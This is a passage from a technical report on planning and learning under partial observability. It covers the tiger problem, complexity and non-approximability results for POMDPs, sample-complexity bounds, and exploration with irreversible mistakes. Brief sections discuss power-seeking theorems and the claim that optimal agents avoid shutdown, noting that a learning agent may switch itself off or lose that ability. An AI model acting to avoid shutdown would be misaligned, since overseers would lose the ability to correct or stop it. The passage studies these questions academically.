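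In the repeated game, a lead of two is enough, although three looks better in the table, because extra listening also delays the next prize. Waiting for a lead of three would be right if the game ended after a single door. Without discounting, the agent would then earn about 5.2 on average after subtracting the listening penalties, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two.

The number of steps left can matter more than the agent's confidence. With one step left, an agent should open a door if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two steps left, it should listen whatever it believes. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to waste its last step listening. It does better to listen first and then open a door.

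An agent that hears less accurately needs more memory. At 85% accuracy, it needs a counter that runs from −2 to 2. At 65%, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should wait to act until one side leads by five. They know of no general limit, based on the problem's size, on how much memory an optimal plan needs. In some POMDPs with only two states, an optimal agent must be able to count without limit.

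### Optimal for what the agent can see

An agent can be optimal, in the sense that no other policy makes better use of its observations, and still do far worse than an agent that sees the state. The tiger problem shows how large the difference can be. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which uses the problem to test planning with language models, sets the discount factor at 0.95. If the game goes on indefinitely, that discount factor gives the following returns:

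| Agent | Best possible return |
|---|---|
| knows where the tiger is before every move | 200 |
| must listen, but hears perfectly | 87.2 |
| hears with 85% accuracy and remembers | 19.4 |
| hears with 85% accuracy and reacts only to the latest sound | −20 |

The agent in the third row follows the optimal plan and earns less than a tenth of what the fully informed agent earns. It also meets the tiger about 3% of the times it opens a door. An observer who knew where the tiger was would see the agent hesitate in front of the right door and sometimes confidently open the wrong one, and might wrongly conclude that it was badly designed or wanted something other than the prize. Telling this agent the tiger's position once, at the start, would raise its return by only 9, because the tiger soon moves.

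Even perfect hearing is much less valuable than seeing the state, since the agent has to spend every other step listening.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) uses the tiger problem to warn against planning as if the state were known and dealing with uncertainty afterwards. If the agent knows which door the tiger is behind, the best action is to open the other door, not to listen. A planner that chooses only among the actions that would be best in each possible state will therefore never listen.

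The last row of the table concerns a memoryless policy, one that chooses each action from the latest observation alone. With only the latest sound to go on, it can't tell a lead of one from a lead of two, and opening a door is worth at most −6.5 on average. Listening has a reward of −1, so the best the policy can do is listen forever, losing 1 on every step for information it never uses. Choosing at random between listening and opening a door doesn't help, although Kaelbling and colleagues note that randomness helps memoryless agents in some other environments, where a fixed response to each observation would trap them in a loop.

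An agent with only a little memory can act optimally under partial observability. In McCallum's maze, a common test problem where several places look alike, one bit of memory is enough for an optimal solution. But nobody can tell from a problem's size how much memory it will take.

### Treating beliefs as states

Any POMDP can be turned back into a fully observable MDP if we treat the agent's belief as the state. The agent always knows its own belief, and the next belief depends only on the present one, the action and the observation. The reward for an action is the average over the states the agent might be in:

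$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

The agent can't increase its reward through wishful thinking, although Kaelbling and colleagues concede that it appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Bayes' rule determines its beliefs, which match the true probabilities if its model of the environment is correct. An optimal policy for this "belief MDP" is therefore also optimal for the original POMDP.

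The power-seeking theorems don't apply to the belief MDP as they stand. The proofs assume finitely many states, but even with two doors there is a possible belief for every probability between 0 and 1. The proofs also permute rewards, which we can't do freely with beliefs. The rewards of the underlying states fix the reward of every belief, so we can't swap the reward for being 60% sure with the reward for being 90% sure and still have a reward function for the original problem.

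Planning is still hard after a partially observable problem is rewritten as a belief MDP. Value iteration needs an entry for each state, and a belief MDP has infinitely many states. A planner could make the number finite by rounding every probability to the nearest tenth, but the number of possible beliefs would still grow from a manageable 92,378 with ten underlying states to more than 40 trillion with a hundred.

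Alternatively, the planner could consider only the beliefs that the agent might actually reach, one for each history of actions and observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so each step multiplies the number of histories by six. There are 60 million after ten steps and nearly four quadrillion after twenty. Most of these histories lead to the same few beliefs because the belief depends only on the lead, but this kind of overlap may not occur in a larger problem.

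The number of plans grows faster still. A plan for several steps has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The tiger problem has 27 plans for two steps and more than 600 trillion for five. Most of them are useless because they are never the best choice, whatever the agent believes at the start. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are useful. Kaelbling and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds the useful plans without listing the others, but it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. They used approximate methods to get a very good solution to a hallway navigation problem with 89 states.

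### How hard it is to find the best policy

Perhaps someone will find a much better algorithm. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any algorithm could handle every POMDP efficiently.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. A problem is "complete" for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

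Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, collect what earlier researchers had proved about deciding whether any policy can earn more than a given amount:

| Environment | Policies allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | any | polynomial time |
| POMDP, limited number of steps | memoryless | NP-complete |
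| POMDP, limited number of steps | with full memory | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, unlimited steps | with full memory | undecidable in some cases |

Full observability makes planning easy only when the list of states is short enough to go through, which is why the first row specifies "with every state listed". The environment of 100 on-off switches has far too many states to list, but a designer could describe it in a page of rules. In general, planning provably cannot be done in time polynomial in the length of such a description, even if the agent sees everything and an approximate solution is enough.

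The PSPACE result, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published in 1987, comes from the way an agent with memory has to respond to chance. An example is a game in which the agent sets one switch, a coin toss sets the next, and so on in turn, and the agent wins if the final arrangement satisfies some rule. A good plan needs a reply to every possible run of coin tosses. With two possible observations at each step, a table of replies would have about two million entries for 20 steps and two quadrillion for 50, so even writing the plan down may be impossible.

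When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy's discounted return reaches a given threshold, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) recall in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. A planner can still come very close to the optimum, given enough time, because discounting makes distant rewards almost worthless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the 200th step adds less than a thousandth to the return, so looking 200 steps ahead is enough. The planner can't always tell whether the optimum reaches the threshold, since the two might be equal. For some criteria without discounting, even a good approximation is uncomputable.

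*Revelations* (2024) describes an exception here too, a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can answer certain questions about behaviour over unlimited time. The paper's version of the tiger problem adds a sound, heard on one listen in twenty, that identifies the tiger's door with certainty.

### Why settling for an approximation does not help

Because exact planning in MDPs is difficult, the practical answer was to accept a near-optimal policy. Lusena and colleagues proved that in POMDPs, guaranteeing a near-optimal policy is just as hard as planning exactly. They mostly measure near-optimality as a fraction of the best policy's value, such as at least half or at least 1%.

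Their argument for memoryless policies begins with 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. The input is a list of clauses, each of which makes up to three demands, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The task is to find out whether one assignment of true and false to the variables can satisfy every clause. We can turn any such list into a POMDP:

1. The agent works through the clauses in order. Within a clause it meets the variables one at a time.
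2. It sees only the name of the variable, not which clause it is in, and answers "true" or "false".
3. If its answer satisfies the clause, it moves on to the next clause. If none of its answers satisfies the clause, the run ends and it earns 0.
4. If it gets through every clause, it earns 1.

A memoryless policy must give the same answer every time it observes the same variable name, so it amounts to a single assignment of values. The best memoryless policy earns 1 if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and 0 otherwise.

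Now suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found a memoryless policy worth at least 1% of the best one. Whenever the best policy earned 1, the algorithm's policy would have to earn at least 0.01. Nothing in this environment is random, so every policy earns exactly 0 or 1, and this one would have to earn 1. We could then solve any 3-SAT problem by running the algorithm and checking whether its policy earned 1. So unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for 1% or any other percentage above zero.

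The argument also holds when failure has a positive reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for failure and 200 for success. A policy that gets at least 1% of 200 gets at least 2, so it must succeed.

Guaranteeing a return within a fixed amount of the optimum is no easier. If an algorithm always came within 5 units of the best return, we could multiply all the rewards by a large enough number to make the 5 units negligible. Lusena and colleagues also show that P = NP would follow from a polynomial-time algorithm that merely finds a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one.

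This environment would be trivial for an agent with memory, because the agent could track which clause it was in and give whatever answer suited that clause. If no reward is negative, it is also easy to tell whether an agent with memory can earn anything at all. It can if some sequence of actions might lead to a reward, because it can follow that sequence. A proof about agents with memory must therefore separate small values from large ones instead of zero from positive.

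Lusena and colleagues do this first for an agent that observes nothing. One of $m$ clauses is picked at random, and the agent isn't told which. The agent then chooses a value for each variable in turn, and survives if its choices satisfy the hidden clause. Memory doesn't help, because the agent has only its own actions to remember. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the agent can be certain to survive. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least one clause, so the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$.

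For a long list of clauses that is a small difference, but repetition makes it large. Suppose the agent has to survive $m^2$ such rounds in a row to earn its reward. Its chance of success is either 1 or at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \le e^{-m}.$$

With ten clauses, the chance of success is either 1 or less than 1 in 20,000. Even a crude approximation is enough to distinguish the two cases, so an approximation algorithm would again solve 3-SAT.

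For agents that observe something and remember it, a similar construction lets chance set some of the variables where the agent can see them, as in the coin-toss game. Lusena and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best achievable return in every such POMDP only if P = PSPACE. This equality would imply P = NP and be even more surprising.

They conclude that one can get plans "efficiently or with quality guarantees, but rarely both". For an agent that sees only part of its environment, no efficient planning method can guarantee a plan within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every case, and a larger computer does not change how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. This matters for the power-seeking theorems because, if no agent can be perfectly optimal, the obvious repair is to assume one that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the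 optimum.

### When observations are informative enough

All of these results concern worst cases. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and lack only a guarantee. Unlike a typical warehouse, the environments in their proofs are designed to encode a logic puzzle, and they hide exactly the fact that the agent needs.

Golowich and colleagues looked for a realistic condition that rules out such environments. They noticed that in one of the classic hardness proofs the agent gets no information at all about the hidden state, so they required every observation to be at least somewhat informative. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs about the state, and let $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ and $\mathbb{O}^\top b'$ be the probabilities of each observation that follow from them. A POMDP is observable, in their sense, if there is a constant $\kappa$ above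 zero such that at every step

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 \quad \text{for all } b, b'.$$

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In words, beliefs that differ a lot must lead the agent to expect noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa = 1/2$. If the agent heard the tiger growl after every action, with the same 85% accuracy, $\kappa$ would be 0.7. A blind agent has $\kappa = 0$.

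Two beliefs about the current state can predict the same observations even when each state produces a different pattern of observations. Suppose a lamp shows red or green in state A, blue or yellow in state B, red or blue in state C, and green or yellow in state D, with equal chances each time. An agent that thinks it is in A or B, with equal probability, expects all four colours equally often, and so does an agent that thinks it is in C or D, with equal probability. One look at the lamp can't help settle which agent is right.

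In observable POMDPs, an agent's current belief depends little on the distant past. Suppose two agents are listening to a tiger on the left. One starts undecided and the other starts 90% sure that the tiger is on the right. Once they have heard "left" two more times than "right", they put the probability of "left" at 97% and 78% respectively. When the lead reaches four, they put it at 99.9% and 99.1%. Their starting beliefs now hardly matter, so an agent that had discarded its early records and restarted at 50% would have lost almost nothing.

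The same happens when the state keeps changing. Moving from one state to another can't push two beliefs further apart, because the same transition probabilities apply to both. An observation can, if it is misleading, but on average it brings them closer. Golowich and colleagues measure the distance between the correct belief $b$ and a mistaken belief $b'$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. On average, an observation reduces it by exactly the divergence between the observations that the two beliefs predict:

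$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_{\text{new}} \,\|\, b'_{\text{new}})\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, b') - \mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{O}^\top b \,\|\, \mathbb{O}^\top b')$$

If a mistaken belief predicts the wrong observations, the actual observations will tend to correct it. Observability ensures that a badly mistaken belief makes such wrong predictions.

This argument alone shows only that old errors fade, but too slowly for an efficient planner. Golowich and colleagues used a more delicate argument to prove that the errors fade exponentially. If an agent with $S$ possible states discards everything except its last $t$ actions and observations, and assumes that all states were equally likely before that, the expected distance between its belief and the correct one is at most $(1-\kappa^4)^t S$. For 100 states and $\kappa = 1/2$, this bound drops below 0.1 after 108 steps. For $\kappa = 0.3$, it takes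 850 steps. The true distance may shrink much sooner, but the figures show how heavily the guarantee depends on good sensors.

A planner can therefore ignore all but a short window of recent history. The window's length grows only logarithmically with the number of states, the number of steps and the precision required. Planning for every possible window takes quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For an input of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ operations, while an exponential running time of $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Neither running time is practical, but the result matters because it shows that the hardest POMDPs are hard because of uninformative observations.

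Golowich and colleagues point out that designers often can't change how an environment behaves but can install more or better sensors, which seems right for a robot. But the observability condition is demanding. Each observation has to carry some information about every aspect of the state, and there must be at least as many possible observations as states. Suppose an agent sees the combination of a safe once and has to open the safe a thousand steps later. If nothing in between hints at the combination, the problem is not observable, and an agent that keeps only recent history will fail. The same is true of an agent that reads an instruction at the start of a long task and never sees it again.

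### Which complexity assumptions still stand

Most of the hardness results above rest on unproved assumptions. The most important, that P and NP differ, is still open, although AI systems have settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the past few months. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which more than a hundred AI agents were still trying to settle it in late November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P and NP differ at 96%, just after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

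Whether P equals PSPACE also appears to be open. Proving them equal would also prove that P = NP, while proving that they differ would mean the result of Lusena and colleagues holds without any assumption.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time on the hardest inputs with $n$ variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. The gain is purely theoretical so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

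The results of Lusena and colleagues do not depend on ETH, and neither does the planning algorithm of Golowich and colleagues. But Golowich and colleagues also used ETH to argue that no algorithm could do much better than theirs on observable POMDPs, and that distinguishing every pair of states would not be enough to make planning easy. With ETH refuted, those two arguments no longer hold. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of ETH could still be true, and that a weaker assumption about 3-SAT may turn out to support them. Until someone shows that it does, a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs remains possible.

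## Learning from limited samples

So far, this report has assumed that the agent knows the rules of its environment, meaning the probability that each action leads to each state and the reward for each action. A learning agent has to discover these rules by acting, or do without them. It makes errors that a planner that knows the rules would avoid, even if it sees the full state and has unlimited computing power.

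### What convergence theorems guarantee

Q-learning, one of the oldest and best-known learning methods, never estimates the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what each action is worth in each state. In the corridor, for example, moving down from the middle cell is worth 0.9. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns $r$ and lands in $s'$, it updates the estimate:

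$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the latest evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that difference the update removes.

Information about the reward spreads back through the corridor one cell at a time. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$. When the agent first steps down from the bottom cell, it earns 1, and the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The second time, the estimate rises to 0.75. If the agent then steps down from the middle cell, the estimate for that move becomes half of $0.9 \times 0.75$, or about 0.34.

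In a finite MDP, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified a proof of this with Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. One motivation was that published convergence proofs have contained serious errors.

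The theorem covers the agent's estimates, not its behavior while it learns. In Zhang's version, the agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule, so it might act at random for a billion steps. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the estimates take to become accurate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the early theory let the number of samples go to infinity while holding the size of the problem fixed, which offers limited guidance for enormous problems.

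The guarantee also requires a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network has no such table. It computes all its estimates from one shared set of numbers, so changing one estimate changes others, and learning can then fail completely. A standard example needs only two states and a single adjustable number, $w$. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and neither ever pays anything, so both are worth 0. The program estimates A's value as $w$ and B's as $2w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, an update at A gives

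$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

After 100 such updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times larger, although its correct value is 0. An update at B multiplies $w$ by 0.96, so $w$ still grows if the program updates both states equally often. If the program updates each state as often as the agent visits it, nearly all the updates are at B, and $w$ shrinks to 0.

Zhang also verified a convergence theorem for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in this example, when the method evaluates one fixed policy using data from that same policy. Q-learning with a neural network meets neither condition. It often works well in practice, but no general theorem guarantees that it will. Steier (2026) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying guarantees for such weighted sums to the features of an arbitrary deep network can create misleading confidence.

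### How many samples a near-optimal policy takes

For finite MDPs, researchers now know roughly how much data is enough. Suppose the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs to be confident of a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is of the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

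leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, first proved matching upper and lower bounds of this order for estimating the values of actions. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding result for policies. A simple method achieves it: estimate the transition probabilities from the samples, then plan as if those estimates were correct. No method can do much better in every MDP.

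Q-learning needs more data, by a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the orders of magnitude are:

| $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ as a share of the largest return | Samples, estimating the model | Samples, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | $10^9$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1% | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1% | $10^{12}$ | $10^{14}$ |

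Q-learning needs extra samples largely because it overestimates the value of actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger estimate averages 0.5. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its next update, and the error spreads to earlier states.

A simple example shows why a patient agent needs so much data. A machine gives a reward of 1 on every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the machine is worth about 75 if it has a 0.34% chance of breaking on each step, and about 77 if the chance is 0.30%. In 100,000 trials, it would break about 340 times at the higher rate and 300 at the lower. Such counts often vary by 15 or 20 by chance, so even that many trials leave some doubt about the true rate. Chen and colleagues use machines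 of this kind to prove the lower bound. In each working state of their hardest environments, one action makes a breakdown slightly less likely than the others do. This action is the same in every state except perhaps one, and the learner has to test every action in every state to find the exception.

These are worst cases. In the corridor with a dry floor, a learner that knew the moves were reliable could try each of the six once and then plan perfectly. But the factor $SA$ is a serious obstacle for large problems. No learner could sample every state of the 100 on-off switches even once. A learner there has to generalise from the states it has visited to others that seem similar, which introduces another kind of error.

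### How small errors grow

Suppose a learner's estimate of every state's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. It scores an action by adding the immediate reward to $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state, so each score is off by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. At worst, it overrates a bad action by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and underrates the best one by the same amount. Its choice can therefore cost it up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$, even if it acts optimally from then on. But the agent may make such a mistake on every step, so its total loss has a bound of the same form as the loss from stopping value iteration early:

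$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98, and an agent can lose that much. For example, suppose an agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0.9802 per step, or leave for a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step. Leaving also gives a reward of 1, so the best return from either state is 100. The agent estimates this return as 100.01 for its current state and 99.99 for the other, each wrong by one part in 10,000. Waiting and leaving then both appear to be worth 99.9901. If the agent always breaks the tie by waiting, its return is 98.02 instead of 100.

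Many learning methods, such as approximate policy iteration, repeatedly estimate the values of the current policy and switch to the actions that look best according to those estimates. A switch never makes the policy worse if the estimates are exact, but it can make the policy worse by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if they have errors of up to $\varepsilon$.

Let $L$ be the most that the current policy falls short of the optimum in any state. Bellman's equation helps here, because applying its right-hand side to two sets of values shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. A switch based on exact estimates would therefore reduce the shortfall to at most $\gamma L$. Allowing for errors in the estimates gives

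$$L_{\text{new}} \le \gamma L + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

After many rounds, this limits the shortfall to about $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are:

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Loss from acting on slightly wrong values | Loss after repeated policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
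| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 19,980 |

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound after repeated policy iteration is 198, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 100. Guaranteeing a policy within 1 of the optimum would require estimates accurate to about 0.00005 on a scale of 0 to 100.

An agent can perform well even when its guarantee is useless. Programs that alternate between approximate evaluation and improvement have beaten the best human players at several games, but we can't infer from those wins how close to optimal the programs are. The $\varepsilon$ in these bounds is the largest error in any state, while training a neural network reduces its average error on the states in its data. Developers can measure that average, but they usually have no way to find the largest error.

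### Finding the reward at all

The sample counts above assume a simulator that can start in any state. Without one, the agent must reach a state before it can learn anything there. For example, suppose a combination lock takes 20 presses, each on one of two buttons. A correct press moves the lock forward one position, and a wrong press resets it to the start. Only opening the lock earns a reward.

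The problem has just 20 positions and two actions, but an agent that presses at random opens the lock about once in a million ($2^{20}$) attempts. Until the lock first opens, every reward is 0 and Q-learning has nothing to learn from. The convergence theorem still applies, because random pressing tries everything infinitely often. But with 40 presses, the agent would need about a trillion attempts on average to open the lock once. Some video games pose the same problem, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even the first reward requires a long series of correct moves.

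Chen and colleagues' result for Q-learning from an agent's own experience replaces $SA$, the number of state-action pairs, with one divided by the share of time the agent spends on the pair it visits least. The lock has 40 pairs. An agent that presses buttons at random tries a given button at the last position about once in two million presses, so the factor rises from 40 to about two million.

An agent that explores deliberately does far better. It can treat every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, which researchers call optimism. The agent then returns to the furthest position it has reached and tries a button there. If the lock resets, the other button must be correct. Each failure reveals one more correct press, so the agent opens the lock by its 21st attempt at the latest.

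Optimism also works when actions have random results. Steier puts the number of episodes needed on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the lock's length doubles $S$ and $H$, which multiplies this number by 16, but it multiplies the number of random attempts by a million.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's, cannot explore. Steier notes that if the records contain nothing about the situations a better policy would lead to, no amount of such data can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

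### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The lock always resets, so a wrong press wastes only one attempt. Much of the theory similarly assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined what happens without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its expected return from its current situation approaches the best return available from there. This requirement sounds modest, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it, because no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

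Even so, such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it presses a red button five times and gains nothing. Its experience so far would be the same in an environment where the sixth press brings the highest possible reward forever, and never pressing the button again would be far from optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, the agent must press a sixth time, and the same argument applies to every later press. The proof assumes only that the agent's rewards do not already converge to the maximum, since it would then have no better reward to find.

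Suppose that some course of action has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 10,000 tries is less than 1 in 20,000, and it falls towards zero as the tries continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call losing this ability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

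An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In another example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives either 0 or 1, and once it starts giving 1, it never stops. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this never happening and 1/4 to it having already happened. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to about 99%. Another try would then be expected to lose more reward than it gains, so the agent stops exploring. If the action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

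This result complicates the claim that optimal agents avoid shutdown. In the eight-state example, the agent knows the reward for Off. A learner with no other source of information can discover that reward only by switching itself off. If it had to become optimal in every possible environment, it would eventually either switch itself off or lose the ability to.

But developers do not hold their agents to that standard, and they mostly train them in environments that restart. A program can lose a million games of Pac-Man in training and learn from each one, so it may learn to avoid dying, at least in situations like those it trained on. The problem Cohen and colleagues describe arises when an agent must learn in an environment that does not restart.

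One proposed solution is an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor choose an action, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, since Mentee and its mentor may never find the best policy. The approach also relies on the mentor not doing anything disastrous.

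*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives conditions under which an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe, but leaves open whether such an agent could also earn high rewards in an MDP with irreversible actions and only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that it can, under standard assumptions. The agent's average loss per step approaches zero over time. This loss is measured against the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. If requests grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 times in the first million steps and 10,000 times in the first hundred million.

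### Learning when the state is hidden

Partial observability makes exploration much harder. Suppose the lock no longer resets or gives any other sign after a wrong press, and either opens or stays shut after 20 presses. The agent learns only whether the whole combination was right, so it can do no better than to try combinations one by one. This takes half a million attempts on average, compared with at most 21 when the agent could see its position.

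Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) use a lock like this in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* to explain why learning a POMDP can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This difficulty is separate from the difficulty of planning. Planning is trivial for an agent that knows the combination, and a faster computer doesn't help an agent that has yet to learn it.

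Liu and colleagues then look for POMDPs in which learning is feasible, which they call weakly revealing. Their condition is nearly the same as Golowich and colleagues' observability condition, with a constant $\alpha$ in place of $\kappa$. For the silent lock, $\alpha$ is 0 because the agent observes the same thing whether or not it has made a mistake.

Their learning algorithm also relies on optimism. In each episode, the agent does the following:

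1. It keeps every model of the environment that explains its data almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. Among these models, it finds the one that offers the highest return under its best policy.
3. It follows that policy for one episode and adds the results to its data.

The agent does well if the chosen model is accurate. If an error in the model lowers the agent's reward, informative observations will eventually expose it, and the agent will discard the model. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed for a near-optimal policy is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The dependence on $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable, so an agent whose sensors reveal very little may need a very large amount of data.

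A single observation may not be enough to tell beliefs apart. One look at the four-coloured lamp could not distinguish "A or B" from "C or D". But if the state stays the same for a second look, red followed by green is possible only in A, the one state that shows both colours. Liu and colleagues extend their result to POMDPs in which $m$ consecutive observations are informative enough. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with $m$, which they prove is also unavoidable in general.

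The lock shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a light comes on at regular intervals if every press so far has been correct. The agent can then work out the combination one block at a time:

| The light reports after every ... | Attempts needed at worst |
|---|---|
| press | 21 |
| 5 presses | 125 |
| 10 presses | 2,047 |
| 20 presses | 1,048,576 |

These results are about how many samples the agent needs, not how much computing time. The agent has to solve a planning problem for each candidate model to find the most promising one, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

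An agent may also reveal the state through its own actions. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure the hidden part of the state, though measuring may cause harm later. If rewards depend only on the visible part, every such problem with finitely many states and steps is weakly revealing over two steps, so the agent can learn a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples. The silent lock therefore seems less typical of real tasks, since a software agent can often open a file or run a test when it is unsure. But the result requires a measurement that reveals everything hidden, and an agent may be unable to learn from any file or test what its user will want next week.

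## Bounded optimality: the best program a given machine can run

Results about planning and learning usually compare an agent with the best possible policy, even if no machine could find that policy and carry it out in time. This standard is sometimes odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who imagined someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of $\pi$. To be perfectly rational, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

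### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. His *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978) traces the idea to a puzzle he came across in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials who ran the city's playgrounds seemed to agree on their aims but kept arguing about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The economics textbooks Simon had studied implied that the officials should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but they couldn't because nobody knew how to measure it.

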